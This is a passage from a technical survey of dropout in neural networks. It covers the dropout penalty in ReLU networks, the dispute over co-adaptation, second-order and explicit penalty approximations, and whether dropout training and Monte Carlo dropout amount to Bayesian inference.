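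Their derivation covers a single output, and the conclusion is a little too strong for networks with several. In those networks, the penalty still subtracts the same amount from each singular value of the least-squares prediction table (scaled by 1/√n), and it can remove the smaller ones entirely. In each remaining direction, the network outputs the least-squares prediction multiplied by a constant. Dropout can therefore limit how many independent combinations of the outputs the network predicts, but not how closely it fits noise in the ones it keeps. Arora and colleagues do obtain useful control in matrix completion, where each training example reveals one entry of an unknown matrix, and in networks with ReLU units.

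## The dropout penalty in networks with ReLU units

Replacing the linear hidden units of the last section with ReLU units hardly changes the formula for the dropout penalty, as long as the mask covers only the last hidden layer. The formula changes much more when a ReLU sits above a masked layer. The penalty can then be negative, it depends on the labels, and the weights that minimise the dropout objective can look strange.

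### One masked hidden layer

With one masked hidden layer, a linear output layer and the squared loss, the dropout penalty is the variance of the masked output, averaged over the training inputs. Let aⱼ be the output of hidden unit j and uⱼ the vector of its outgoing weights. The multipliers rⱼ/q are independent and each has variance λ, so the penalty is, as before,

λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² · (average of aⱼ²).

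This is exact for any activation function and for any layers below the masked one.

The ReLU matters when one tries to express the penalty in terms of the weights alone. Suppose that unit j adds no constant, so that aⱼ = max(0, vⱼ · x), and that the input distribution is symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally likely. For any number z, max(0, z)² + max(0, −z)² = z². The average of aⱼ² is therefore half the average of (vⱼ · x)², which is ‖vⱼ‖² if the inputs are also isotropic. As Arora and colleagues proved, the expected penalty is then

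(λ/2) Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖²,

or λ/2 times the squared path norm. A linear hidden layer with the same weights has exactly twice this penalty.

The step from this penalty to the nuclear norm does not carry over to ReLU networks. In a linear network, rotating the hidden units can spread the penalty evenly over them without changing the function. A ReLU network generally computes a different function after such a rotation, so equalising the penalty across its units can reduce accuracy.

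If the inputs aren't symmetric, the penalty may not limit the path norm at all. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit with only negative weights outputs zero on every image. It adds nothing to the penalty, however large its weights are, but with large weights it would produce a large output on an input with negative entries. Arora and colleagues proved more generally that for any number C, there are inputs of length 1 and a single ReLU unit whose root-mean-square output is at most 1, although its weight vector is longer than C. The penalty restricts the weights only through the units' outputs on the training data.

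To bound the error on new data using the penalty, Arora and colleagues assume that the ReLU preserves at least a fraction β of the second moment of v · x, for every weight vector v. Symmetric inputs satisfy this with β = 1/2. Raw images do not, because their pixel values are never negative, so a unit with only negative weights outputs zero for every image. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply each training image by −1 with probability one half, which makes the inputs symmetric. They report that this did not affect the performance of networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

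### Masks below a ReLU

Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, studied ReLU networks with a linear output and the squared loss in which the mask covers the inputs and every hidden layer. Let F be the masked output, F₀ the full network's output and y the target. Expanding (F − y)² around F₀ gives the penalty for one example as

average of (F − F₀)² + 2(F₀ − y) · average of (F − F₀).

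If the average masked output equals the full network's output, the second term is zero and the penalty is the variance of F. Otherwise the penalty depends on the target, which is why the penalty for the earlier single ReLU unit was 4 − y.

One of their examples has two inputs with values 1 and −1, two hidden units, and every weight equal to 1. The full network outputs 0 because the inputs cancel. The masked network's output is nonzero only if the mask keeps the first input, removes the second, and keeps at least one hidden unit. At q = 1/2, the masked network outputs 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16, and 0 otherwise. If the target is 8, the average squared error is 54 for the masked networks and 64 for the full network, so the penalty is 54 − 64 = −10.

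For keep probability q, the penalty in this example is 2(1 − q²)/q² − 4y(1 − q). At y = 8, it is zero without dropout, falls to its minimum of −10 when dropout removes half the units, and is +6 when dropout removes three quarters. The dropout rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how strongly dropout regularises such a network.

Helmbold and Long proved that the dropout penalty can be negative only if some weight, input or constant is negative. If none of them is negative, every ReLU receives a sum of at least zero under every dropout mask, so the network behaves like a linear one and the penalty is a variance, which cannot be negative.

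### Rescaling weights between layers

For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). Multiplying a layer's incoming weights and its units' constants by c therefore multiplies the layer's outputs by c, and dividing the next layer's weights by c undoes the change. This works under every mask, because a removed unit outputs zero at either scale. The network's output under each mask stays the same, and so do the dropout objective and the penalty.

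Helmbold and Long point out that the dropout objective of a network with at least one hidden layer therefore has no isolated local minima. Changing c continuously from any minimum gives other weights with the same objective value. The minima form curves or larger sets, which include networks with arbitrarily large weights in one layer.

An L2 penalty does change under this rescaling. A chain of two weights of 1 has a sum of squares of 2, whereas the weights 10 and 0.1 have the same product but a sum of squares of 100.01. For two weights with product t, the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal in size, and it is then 2|t|. An L2 penalty on both layers thus acts like an absolute-value penalty on the product, and it can push the product to exactly zero. Helmbold and Long worked this out for a network with one hidden layer and two equally likely examples, an input x with target 1 and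 the zero input with target 0. If the L2 penalty is κ/2 times the sum of squared weights and κ exceeds half the length of x, all weights are zero at the minimum and the network outputs 1/2 for both inputs.

Multiplying x by 10 would raise that threshold tenfold. With dropout, rescaling an input feature does not change how well the minimisers can fit the data, because the first layer's weights can absorb the change, as in linear regression. Helmbold and Long also tested this by training a network with five inputs and five hidden units on ten random examples, multiplying the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The training error was sensitive to the scale with the L2 penalty but not with dropout.

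### Growth with depth

The path norm multiplies weights along a path, so the penalty can grow very quickly with depth. Helmbold and Long showed this with a network of d inputs and L hidden layers of m units, in which all weights have the same positive value c and the input is all ones. No ReLU ever receives a negative sum. The masked output is then the full network's output y times one factor for each masked layer, namely the number of units kept divided by its average. The square of such a factor averages 1 + λ/m, or 1 + λ/d for the input layer, and the factors are independent. The penalty is therefore

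y² · [(1 + λ/d)(1 + λ/m)ᴸ − 1].

The bracketed expression is the factor ν from deep linear networks, with the inputs treated as an extra masked layer. The table shows the result for 16 inputs, 16 units per hidden layer, weights of 1/8 and q = 1/2, so each layer doubles the values it receives.

| Hidden layers | Output y | Sum of squared weights | Dropout penalty | Penalty divided by y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
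| 1 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 32 | 16.25 | 363 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 36.25 | about 874,000 | 0.83 |

The sum of squared weights grows linearly with depth, but the dropout penalty grows exponentially. Helmbold and Long therefore suggest that the dropout penalty may reflect the richness of a deep network's behaviour better than an L2 penalty does.

However, most of this growth comes from the output, which grows exponentially with depth because the weights stay fixed. If the target were the same at every depth, only the last column would matter. That column also eventually grows exponentially, but at a rate of λ/m per layer, so the growth is slow unless the network is about as deep as it is wide. The theorem gives the penalty for only one setting of the weights, and other weights can fit the same example with a smaller penalty.

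### Negative weights for a sum of inputs

Negative weights can be surprising when the data can be fit without them. Suppose that half the examples have all d inputs equal to 1 and target 1, and the other half have all d inputs equal to 0 and target 0. Summing the inputs and dividing by d fits these examples perfectly. But the dropout masks make this sum unreliable, because it depends on how many inputs they keep.

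Helmbold and Long's alternative is a group of d hidden units. Unit i has weight 1 from input i, weight −1 from every earlier input and weight 0 from every later one, so it is active only if input i remains and all earlier inputs are dropped. As long as any input remains, exactly one unit is active, and the sum of the group does not depend on how many inputs remain. For two inputs and q = 1/2, the hidden layers compare as follows.

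| Inputs kept | Masked inputs | max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) | max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| second only | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| full network | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

When d, the number of inputs, is large, the group almost always gives the same sum, because the mask removes all d inputs with probability only 2⁻ᵈ. The masks on the hidden units still cause variance, but using many copies of the group averages it out. As the width grows, the dropout objective approaches ½ · 2⁻ᵈ.

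Networks without negative weights can't match this. In such a network, adding an input raises the output at least as much when other inputs are present as when they are missing, so the average output is a convex function of the number of inputs kept. It must rise from about 0 with no inputs to about 1 with d/2 of them, so its slope around d/2 is at least about 2/d. The number kept typically varies by about √d/2, which changes the output by at least about 1/√d and makes the squared error at least of order 1/d. Helmbold and Long proved that the dropout objective of a network without negative weights is at least 1/(36d) if d is above 18, so when the hidden layers are wide enough, every minimiser has at least one negative weight. They proved the same for d = 2, where the objective is at least 1/8 without negative weights and can come arbitrarily close to 1/10 with them.

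With 64 inputs and one hidden layer, the proof requires about 74,000 hidden units before the groups beat the bound for non-negative weights, although the true threshold may be lower.

In the last row of the table, the group's sum is 2 under almost every mask but 1 in the full network. If the output weights are right for the masked networks, the full network predicts 1/2 where the target is 1. Not every solution with negative weights has this defect. If s is the sum of the inputs, max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1) equals 1 in the full network and under every mask that keeps at least one input. Enough copies of these two units bring the objective just as low. Minimizing the dropout objective does not guarantee a good full network here, because the masks are applied below a ReLU.

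In an earlier version of the paper, Helmbold and Long (2017) also checked whether ordinary training finds negative weights. They trained 1,000 pairs of networks, with five inputs and hidden layers of 50 units, on this data. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but only one trained with dropout. That network ended up with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. One reason the network trained without dropout sometimes had more may be that its units never change if their random starting weights leave them inactive on both examples, so they keep their negative weights.

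### The dispute over co-adaptation

Helmbold and Long regard these negative weights as arguably a case of co-adaptation, and so as evidence against the claim that dropout prevents it. The data give no reason to subtract one input from another. A weight of −1 from the first input to the second hidden unit makes sense only because the first hidden unit already responds to that input. They conclude that the relationship between dropout and co-adaptation is "not a simple one". In their earlier analysis of logistic regression, dropout instead discouraged pairs of weights that help only in combination.

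Arora and colleagues disagree, and they use a different definition. They measure the contribution of hidden unit j by ψⱼ = |uⱼ| times the root-mean-square of aⱼ. Co-adaptation then means that a few units account for most of the network's output. With m hidden units, their measure is

φ = (sum of the ψⱼ) / √(m · sum of the ψⱼ²),

which is 1 if all units contribute equally and 1/√m if only one unit contributes. The dropout penalty is λ times the sum of the ψⱼ². For a given sum of the ψⱼ, it is smallest when they are all equal, so the penalty favours a high φ.

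They then measured φ in networks with one hidden layer and various widths, trained to tell the MNIST digits 4 and 7 apart with dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Higher dropout rates gave a φ closer to 1. Even without dropout, the trained networks had less co-adaptation than the measure's extreme case. At a fixed dropout rate, φ fell as the networks became wider, which fits a penalty that weakens with width.

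The measurement supports their claim under their definition, but the definition leaves out something the word originally covered. Hinton and colleagues were worried about a unit that is helpful only alongside several specific other units. The following pairs of units all produce an output of 3 at some input.

| Contributions | φ | Dropout penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
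| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 and −7 | 0.98 | 149 |

In the last pair, each unit is badly wrong without the other, which is what Hinton and colleagues described. But φ doesn't depend on signs, so its value for this pair wrongly indicates almost no co-adaptation. The dropout penalty is very high for the pair, so dropout does discourage this kind of dependence between units of the last hidden layer.

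In the groups of units with negative weights, by contrast, removing one hidden unit does not make the others harmful, and the second unit substitutes for the first when the first input is missing. The weights depend on each other, but this makes the network more robust to removal. This dependence is hard to call a failure of dropout in Hinton and colleagues' sense, although it conflicts with their suggestion that each unit learns to be useful largely by itself.

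*Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) defines co-adaptation differently, as how much random changes in lower layers alter the distribution of a layer's activity. In the paper's tests, penalizing this quantity reproduced the performance benefits of ordinary dropout. By this measure, the groups are strongly co-adapted in their own layer, because the mask decides which unit is active, but only weakly in the next layer up, where the sum stays the same.

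I therefore don't expect a single answer, because the two main claims also concern different networks. In Helmbold and Long's analysis, negative weights counteract the variance from masked inputs below a ReLU. Arora and colleagues analyze networks where dropout masks only the hidden layer, so there is no such variance to counteract.

### A second-order formula for any smooth loss

The exact results above require the squared loss, and most also require simple weights. Wei and colleagues derived an approximate penalty for deep networks with any smooth loss, extending the quadratic approximation for logistic regression to hidden layers.

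Let hⱼ be the output of unit j in the masked layer. The mask changes it by δⱼ = (rⱼ/q − 1)hⱼ, which averages zero and has variance λhⱼ². Now expand the loss as a function of the hⱼ. The first-order term averages to zero. In the second-order term, the products of different δⱼ average to zero because the mask entries are independent, which leaves

penalty ≈ (λ/2) Σⱼ hⱼ² · (second derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ).

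The loss depends on hⱼ through the network's outputs z₁, z₂ and so on. The chain rule splits its second derivative into two parts:

Σₖₗ Hₖₗ (∂zₖ/∂hⱼ)(∂zₗ/∂hⱼ) + Σₖ (∂loss/∂zₖ)(∂²zₖ/∂hⱼ²),

where Hₖₗ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ and zₗ. Wei and colleagues keep only the part with Hₖₗ. The part with ∂²zₖ/∂hⱼ² comes from the curvature of the network above the mask. It can be negative, which makes it unsuitable as a penalty, and they cite evidence that it matters less in practice. With several masked layers, they add up the formula over the layers.

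The approximation therefore discards all terms of third and higher order in the δⱼ, as well as the curvature of the network's outputs. It also omits the joint effect of masks in different layers, such as the λ² term in a linear network with two masked layers, because that term is fourth order.

If the masked layer feeds a linear output and the loss is squared, the formula equals the exact penalty. If the mask is below a ReLU, the formula can be substantially wrong. A ReLU network's outputs are piecewise linear in hⱼ, so their second derivative is zero except at the kinks, and the formula misses the effect of masks that push a unit across a kink. For the unit with inputs (1, 1), weights (2, −1) and q = 1/2, the approximate penalty is 5 for every target y, while the exact penalty is 4 − y. The approximation is never negative when the loss is convex, and for the squared and cross-entropy losses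 it doesn't depend on the labels. In both respects it resembles the penalty for logistic regression more than the exact penalty for a ReLU network.

With half the units removed, every unit's output either disappears or doubles, which is a large change. Wei and colleagues argue that the relative change in the next layer can be much smaller because that layer sums over many units. They tested this on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with about 890,000 words and symbols. The dropout penalty averaged 0.053 over the training set, and the approximation was 0.009 too low, so it captured just over 80% of the penalty in this network.

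For the cross-entropy loss, Hₖₖ is pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the probability the network gives label k. As in logistic regression, this is near zero when pₖ is close to 0 or 1. In a language model, where the labels are possible next words, the penalty therefore acts mainly on the scores of words with intermediate probabilities.

### Separating the penalty from the noise

In the experiment described at the start, Wei and colleagues separated the penalty from the noise of the random steps by averaging the loss over k masks, which divides the variance of the noise by k. To restore the missing noise, they drew two more masks and took the difference between their gradients. This difference has mean zero and twice the variance of the noise from one mask, so multiplying it by √(½(1 − 1/k)) gives it exactly the variance that averaging removed.

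They then replaced both effects with formulas. They added the approximate penalty to the loss and computed the artificial noise from the gradient of the expansion's first-order term, which averages to zero. The table gives the best perplexity LSTMs reached on held-out text from the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, and lower is better.

| Training method | Perplexity |
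|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| L2 penalty, tuned | 112.04 |
| Approximate penalty with H replaced by the identity, tuned | 108.76 |
| Approximate penalty | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |
| Approximate penalty and artificial noise | 72.99 |

The penalty alone brought most of the improvement, but matched dropout only when combined with the noise. It also did better than dropout averaged over 32 masks, which has nearly the same objective and very little noise. With the identity matrix in place of Hₖₗ, the penalty was hardly better than L2, so the weighting matters a great deal. These experiments used a dropout rate of 0.4 on most layers, along with connection masking. The formulas made each training step about three times as slow, so they are more useful for understanding dropout than for replacing it.

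How much the noise mattered depended on the amount of data. Wei and colleagues also trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words and symbols.

| Training method | Perplexity, full data | Perplexity, a fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 29.45 | not reported |
| Dropout, one mask per step | 23.39 | 46.05 |
| Dropout, two masks | 23.13 | 46.07 |
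| Dropout, four masks | 23.14 | 47.40 |
| Approximate penalty alone | 24.12 | not reported |

On the full data, reducing the noise did not hurt performance, and the penalty alone came within 0.73 of dropout. On a fifth of the data, training with four masks did somewhat worse than training with one. These results are from 2020, and the models are small by current standards.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate a penalty from the trained network instead of deriving it. The gradient of the ordinary training loss is usually not zero at the trained weights. They assume that an unknown penalty balances this gradient, and they fit the penalty's coefficients to do so. To check the fit, one retrains the network with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. They used the method to estimate the L2 effect of dropout in deep networks and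 how it varies with the dropout rate and the architecture. By the rescaling result, an L2 penalty can only approximate the dropout penalty of a ReLU network, because the L2 penalty depends on how the size of the weights is divided between layers and the dropout penalty doesn't.

### An explicit penalty for transformers

Chizat and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, training with a penalty added to the loss is equivalent to masking units in the limit of large width, if the keep probability and the learning rate shrink suitably as the width grows. There is no such theorem for transformers, but in *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) derived a penalty meant to replace dropout.

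A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, which are pieces of text or of an image, each described by a list of features. In each attention layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, all linear functions of its features. The score between two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

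Agrawal and colleagues measure how much each of these linear steps changes when a mask removes some of its input features. For queries and keys, they use the squared change in the attention scores; for values, the squared change in the values; and for the feed-forward network, the squared change in the output of each weight matrix. They average each term over masks, halve it, and add it to the training loss with its own adjustable strength.

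Unlike in the dropout penalty, each term here measures a change inside the network but not its effect on the loss through the later layers. There is also no counterpart to Wei and colleagues' weights Hₖₗ, which made a large difference in language models. The derivation leaves out the usual factor 1/q for kept features. With that factor, the product of the changes in two different features averages to zero, and only the squares of single features remain, as in Arora and colleagues' formula. Without it, products of different features remain, with the coefficient (1 − q)², the probability that the mask removes both. Agrawal and colleagues regard these products as an advantage because they capture interactions between features, but the products appear only because the factor is missing.

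The coefficient for a single feature is wrong as well. A mask removes a feature with probability 1 − q, but the derivation uses (1 − q)², as if the feature had to be removed twice. At a dropout rate of 0.2, this gives 0.04 instead of 0.2. Because the derivation uses the same coefficient everywhere, its penalty for a linear step simplifies to ½(1 − q)² times the sum of the squared outputs, with no masks involved. The query and key penalties are then identical, since both are proportional to the sum of the squared attention scores. The experiments are consistent with this, with CIFAR-10 accuracies of 83.92% for the query penalty and 84.06% for the key penalty.

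Agrawal and colleagues compared their penalty with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.2, averaging five runs for each method. The image classifiers had seven layers, and the other networks had two. The table shows the best version of each approach.

| Task | Ordinary dropout | Explicit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, accuracy | 85.45% | 86.38% |
| CIFAR-100 images, accuracy | 59.11% | 56.81% |
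| Actions in video, Kinetics features, mean average precision | 64.58% | 64.68% |
| Actions in video, ActivityNet features, mean average precision | 55.87% | 56.51% |
| Music genres, accuracy | 85.00% | 85.78% |

They conclude that the penalty matches or outperforms ordinary dropout. This conclusion is fair for CIFAR-10 and the video and music tasks, where most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but not for CIFAR-100, where the penalty was more than two points worse than dropout. The penalty also had an extra strength parameter to tune, which gave it a small advantage.

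Arora and colleagues' formula reached 86.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.42% on CIFAR-100 when applied only to the feed-forward network. This was close to the new penalty without attention terms, which reached 86.14% and 56.81%. When Agrawal and colleagues also applied the formula to the queries, keys or values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 47% and 61%. None of these runs restored the noise that masking adds to training, so we can't tell whether the deficit on CIFAR-100 comes from the approximations in the penalty or from the missing noise.

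## Whether the dropout objective is Bayesian inference

Dropout masks are normally used only during training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using them for prediction too. Their method runs the trained network many times on the same input, with a new mask each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of the network's uncertainty. They justified this by arguing that dropout training is approximate Bayesian inference.

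### Bayesian and variational inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability that each weight setting gives to the training data, rescaled to add up to one. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability.

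Suppose a model has a single weight w with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is w plus normal noise of variance 1. After n observations that average 3, the posterior is normal with mean 3n/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The posterior mean is 2.73 after 10 observations and 3.00 after 10,000. The posterior standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty about w, falls from 0.30 to 0.01.

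For a neural network, the rescaling requires an integral over all the weights, which nobody can compute exactly. Variational inference instead picks, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. It is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. For any Q,

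log probability of the data = bound + KL(Q‖posterior), where

bound = (average over Q of the log probability of the data given the weights) − KL(Q‖prior).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on Q, so the Q with the highest bound is also closest to the posterior. Computing the bound requires the prior but not the posterior.

### Dropout as a variational objective

In Gal and Ghahramani's model, the network's weights have independent normal priors, here with variance 1, and the targets equal the network's output plus normal noise of variance 1/τ. They derived the model by approximating a deep Gaussian process, a type of distribution over functions, with a finite number of hidden units, but they note that one can equally well start from the network.

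Under the approximating distribution Q, the weights leading out of unit j equal a vector θⱼ with probability q and are all zero with probability 1 − q. Drawing weights from Q is the same as running a masked network, with the factor 1/q included in θⱼ. Training adjusts only the vectors θⱼ.

For normal noise, the log probability of a target is −(τ/2)(F − y)² plus a constant, where F is the masked output. Averaging over masks and summing over the N training examples gives the first term of the bound, which is −Nτ/2 times the dropout objective, plus a constant. An ordinary dropout step, with one random mask per example, gives an unbiased estimate of this term. This part of the argument involves no approximation and holds for any depth and activation function.

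The divergence from the prior is harder. Gal and Ghahramani replaced each of the two possible values of a weight vector with a narrow normal distribution of standard deviation σ around it. For wide layers and small σ, they approximated the divergence as (q/2) Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖² plus a term that depends only on σ, which they dropped. After dividing by Nτ, maximising the bound means minimising

½ · (dropout objective) + q/(2Nτ) · Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖².

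This is dropout training with an L2 penalty, a combination that many people already used.

Under the Bayesian interpretation, the L2 strength κ determines the noise level, since the noise precision is τ = q/(2Nκ). With q = 0.9, κ = 0.0001 and 1,000 examples, τ is 4.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.47. With the same κ and 10,000 examples, the implied standard deviation rises to 1.49, although the data are no noisier. To keep the noise level and the prior fixed, κ must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

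Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of T masked networks to make a prediction, and uses the variance of those outputs plus 1/τ as the prediction's variance. The average can differ from the full network's output, but the more important difference is that Monte Carlo dropout also provides a variance.

In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets, and dropout gave the test targets the highest average log probability on all ten. On Boston house prices it scored −2.46, compared with −2.57 and −2.90 for the others. However, Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005, and tuned the noise precision τ on validation data. The same network without dropout reached −2.59 on the house prices. Most of the predicted spread therefore probably came from the tuned noise and not from the dropout masks.

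### The mask as the unknown

*A Bayesian Encourages Dropout* (Maeda, 2014) instead treats the mask as the unknown quantity and the weights as parameters that training adjusts, so it needs no distribution over weights. The prior gives each mask its usual dropout probability. The approximating distribution is also over masks, so its divergence from the prior is finite.

Ordinary dropout uses the prior over masks as the approximating distribution. The divergence from the prior is then zero, and the variational bound equals minus the loss, summed over the examples and averaged over masks. The dropout objective with no L2 penalty is therefore a variational bound, but one in which the data change only the weights and never the probabilities of the masks.

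In the single-weight model with q = 1/2 and ten observations averaging 3, the dropout minimiser outputs 3 when the mask keeps the weight and 0 when it doesn't. The exact posterior odds of keeping the weight are e⁴⁵ to one, but the approximating distribution still gives each mask probability 1/2. Maeda proposed also adjusting the dropout rates during training, to tighten the bound and bring the predictions closer to the Bayesian ones.

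### Why the divergence is infinite

In Gal and Ghahramani's version, unlike Maeda's, the bound is minus infinity whatever the weights are, so it cannot be used to compare them. A normal prior gives any single point probability zero, and so does the posterior, but dropout's approximating distribution puts all its probability on a finite number of points. This makes the ratio inside the divergence infinite.

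The table shows what happens as σ shrinks, for one weight with a standard normal prior and q = 1/2.

| σ | Divergence for θ = 1 | Divergence for θ = 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 5.96 | 6.71 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻³³ | 75.04 | 75.79 | 0.75 |

Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged that the divergence grows without bound as σ goes to zero. They suggested setting σ to the smallest difference a computer can represent, such as 10⁻³³, so that the diverging term is a large constant. This works in practice because the difference in divergence between two settings of the weight doesn't depend on σ, as the last column shows. It equals the difference in the L2 term, (q/2)(2² − 1²).

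Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, turned this into a theorem. They subtract a number that grows without limit as σ shrinks but is the same for all weight settings, and they prove that what remains tends to

average over Q of log(Q's probability of the point / the prior's density there).

They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence. The theorem assumes the prior has a continuous density and Q puts all its probability on points with rational coordinates, which include all weights a computer can store. Rounding both distributions to an ever finer grid, which Gal had proposed as an alternative, leads to the same limit.

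For dropout, the limit is (q/2)‖θⱼ‖² plus a constant, because the negative log of a normal density is half the squared length of the weight vector plus a constant, and the vector is θⱼ with probability q. The L2 term is therefore exact. The original derivation relied on wide layers and normally distributed θⱼ, and Hron and colleagues point out that trained weights need not satisfy such assumptions.

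The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, and the objective it gives is no longer a lower bound on the log probability of the data. That objective is therefore not a safe way to choose the prior, which Hron and colleagues suggest may be why people have to tune the prior on validation data. They also leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good approximation to the posterior. It does give a sensible answer in one simple case, where the target is a normal distribution and the approximation has to lie on a lower-dimensional subspace. The best subspace then follows the directions of greatest variance, as in principal component analysis.

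### The improper prior of Gaussian dropout

A related method, variational Gaussian dropout, has a more serious problem. It multiplies each weight by a normal random factor with mean 1 instead of by rⱼ/q. The method is designed to add no penalty on the size of the weights, and the only prior with this property is proportional to 1/|w|. This prior cannot be scaled to integrate to one, because its integral is infinite both near zero and far from it.

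Such improper priors sometimes lead to a proper posterior, but Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, showed that this one generally does not. If the probability of the data is nonzero at w = 0 and continuous in w, it stays above some positive constant when w is near 0. The unnormalized posterior is then at least that constant times 1/|w| near 0, so its integral is infinite too. Networks with the usual activation functions and losses meet this condition.

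Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights doesn't help, because the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. In logistic regression with one weight w and one observation, x = 1 with label 1, the posterior mean of w is about 15 if the prior covers |w| from e⁻⁵ to e⁵, and about 1,100 if it covers e⁻¹⁰ to e¹⁰.

Hron and colleagues conclude that variational Gaussian dropout is a form of penalised training that may work well but is not approximate Bayesian inference. Their conclusion doesn't apply to ordinary dropout, where the normal prior leads to a proper posterior.

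### Whether the spread measures ignorance

A well-defined objective can still give a poor approximation to the posterior. In the single-weight model, Gal and Ghahramani's objective with q = 1/2 gives θ = 3n/(n + 1), which is the posterior mean, but the approximating distribution also gives probability 1/2 to a weight of zero.

| Observations | Exact posterior: mean | Standard deviation | Masked outputs: mean | Standard deviation |
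|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.73 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The Bayesian uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate, but the spread of the outputs over dropout masks doesn't. A network with many units would have a smaller spread. In a linear network, however, the spread depends on the dropout rate, the width and the size of the output, not on the number of examples, so it can shrink to zero with more data only if the dropout rate falls as well.

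Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, made a similar point with a linear model of ten weights, where the exact posterior is a normal distribution. Dropout replaces it with a distribution over 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate points. They emphasise that none of these points is the true model, which therefore has probability zero. That objection alone is weak, since a normal distribution also gives any single point probability zero, although its density at the true model is positive. Their stronger objection is that the vector θ and the dropout rate determine all 1,024 points, so the many peaks come from the design of the method and reflect nothing about the data.

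### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved a convexity result which implies that a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and unmasked inputs cannot be confident at two well-separated clusters of data and much less confident between them. This holds for all weights, so changing the optimiser, prior or L2 strength cannot remove the limit.

This would be harmless if the exact posterior had the same property, as it does in Bayesian linear regression. Foong and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data, using networks with 50 hidden units. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and also computed the Gaussian process that such networks approach as their width grows. Both were clearly more uncertain between the clusters than near them, whereas Monte Carlo dropout was equally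 confident in both places.

Two hidden layers remove this obstacle in theory, but trained networks still underestimated the uncertainty between the clusters. The standard deviation there under Monte Carlo dropout was often about ten times smaller than under the infinite-width Gaussian process, and adding more layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started variational training from settings that already had high uncertainty between the clusters, training removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the underestimate.

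They then tested whether this matters for active learning, in which a model is used to choose which examples to label next. The data were 11,934 measurements on ship propulsion with 14 inputs each. They started each model with five random examples, then added the example with the highest predicted variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1.

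| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen examples | Dropout, random examples | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing training points by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. With dropout, it tripled the error for networks with one hidden layer and made little difference for deeper ones. Foong and colleagues concluded that this happened because the dropout networks did not become more certain about clusters they had already sampled heavily, a behavior the single-weight example would suggest.

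### A comparison from December 2025

The more recent *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested networks with two hidden layers, which the convexity theorem doesn't cover. The data came from a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and the training set excluded inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The networks were trained on 15, 50 or 150 points with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and on 50 points with noise of standard deviation 0.2.

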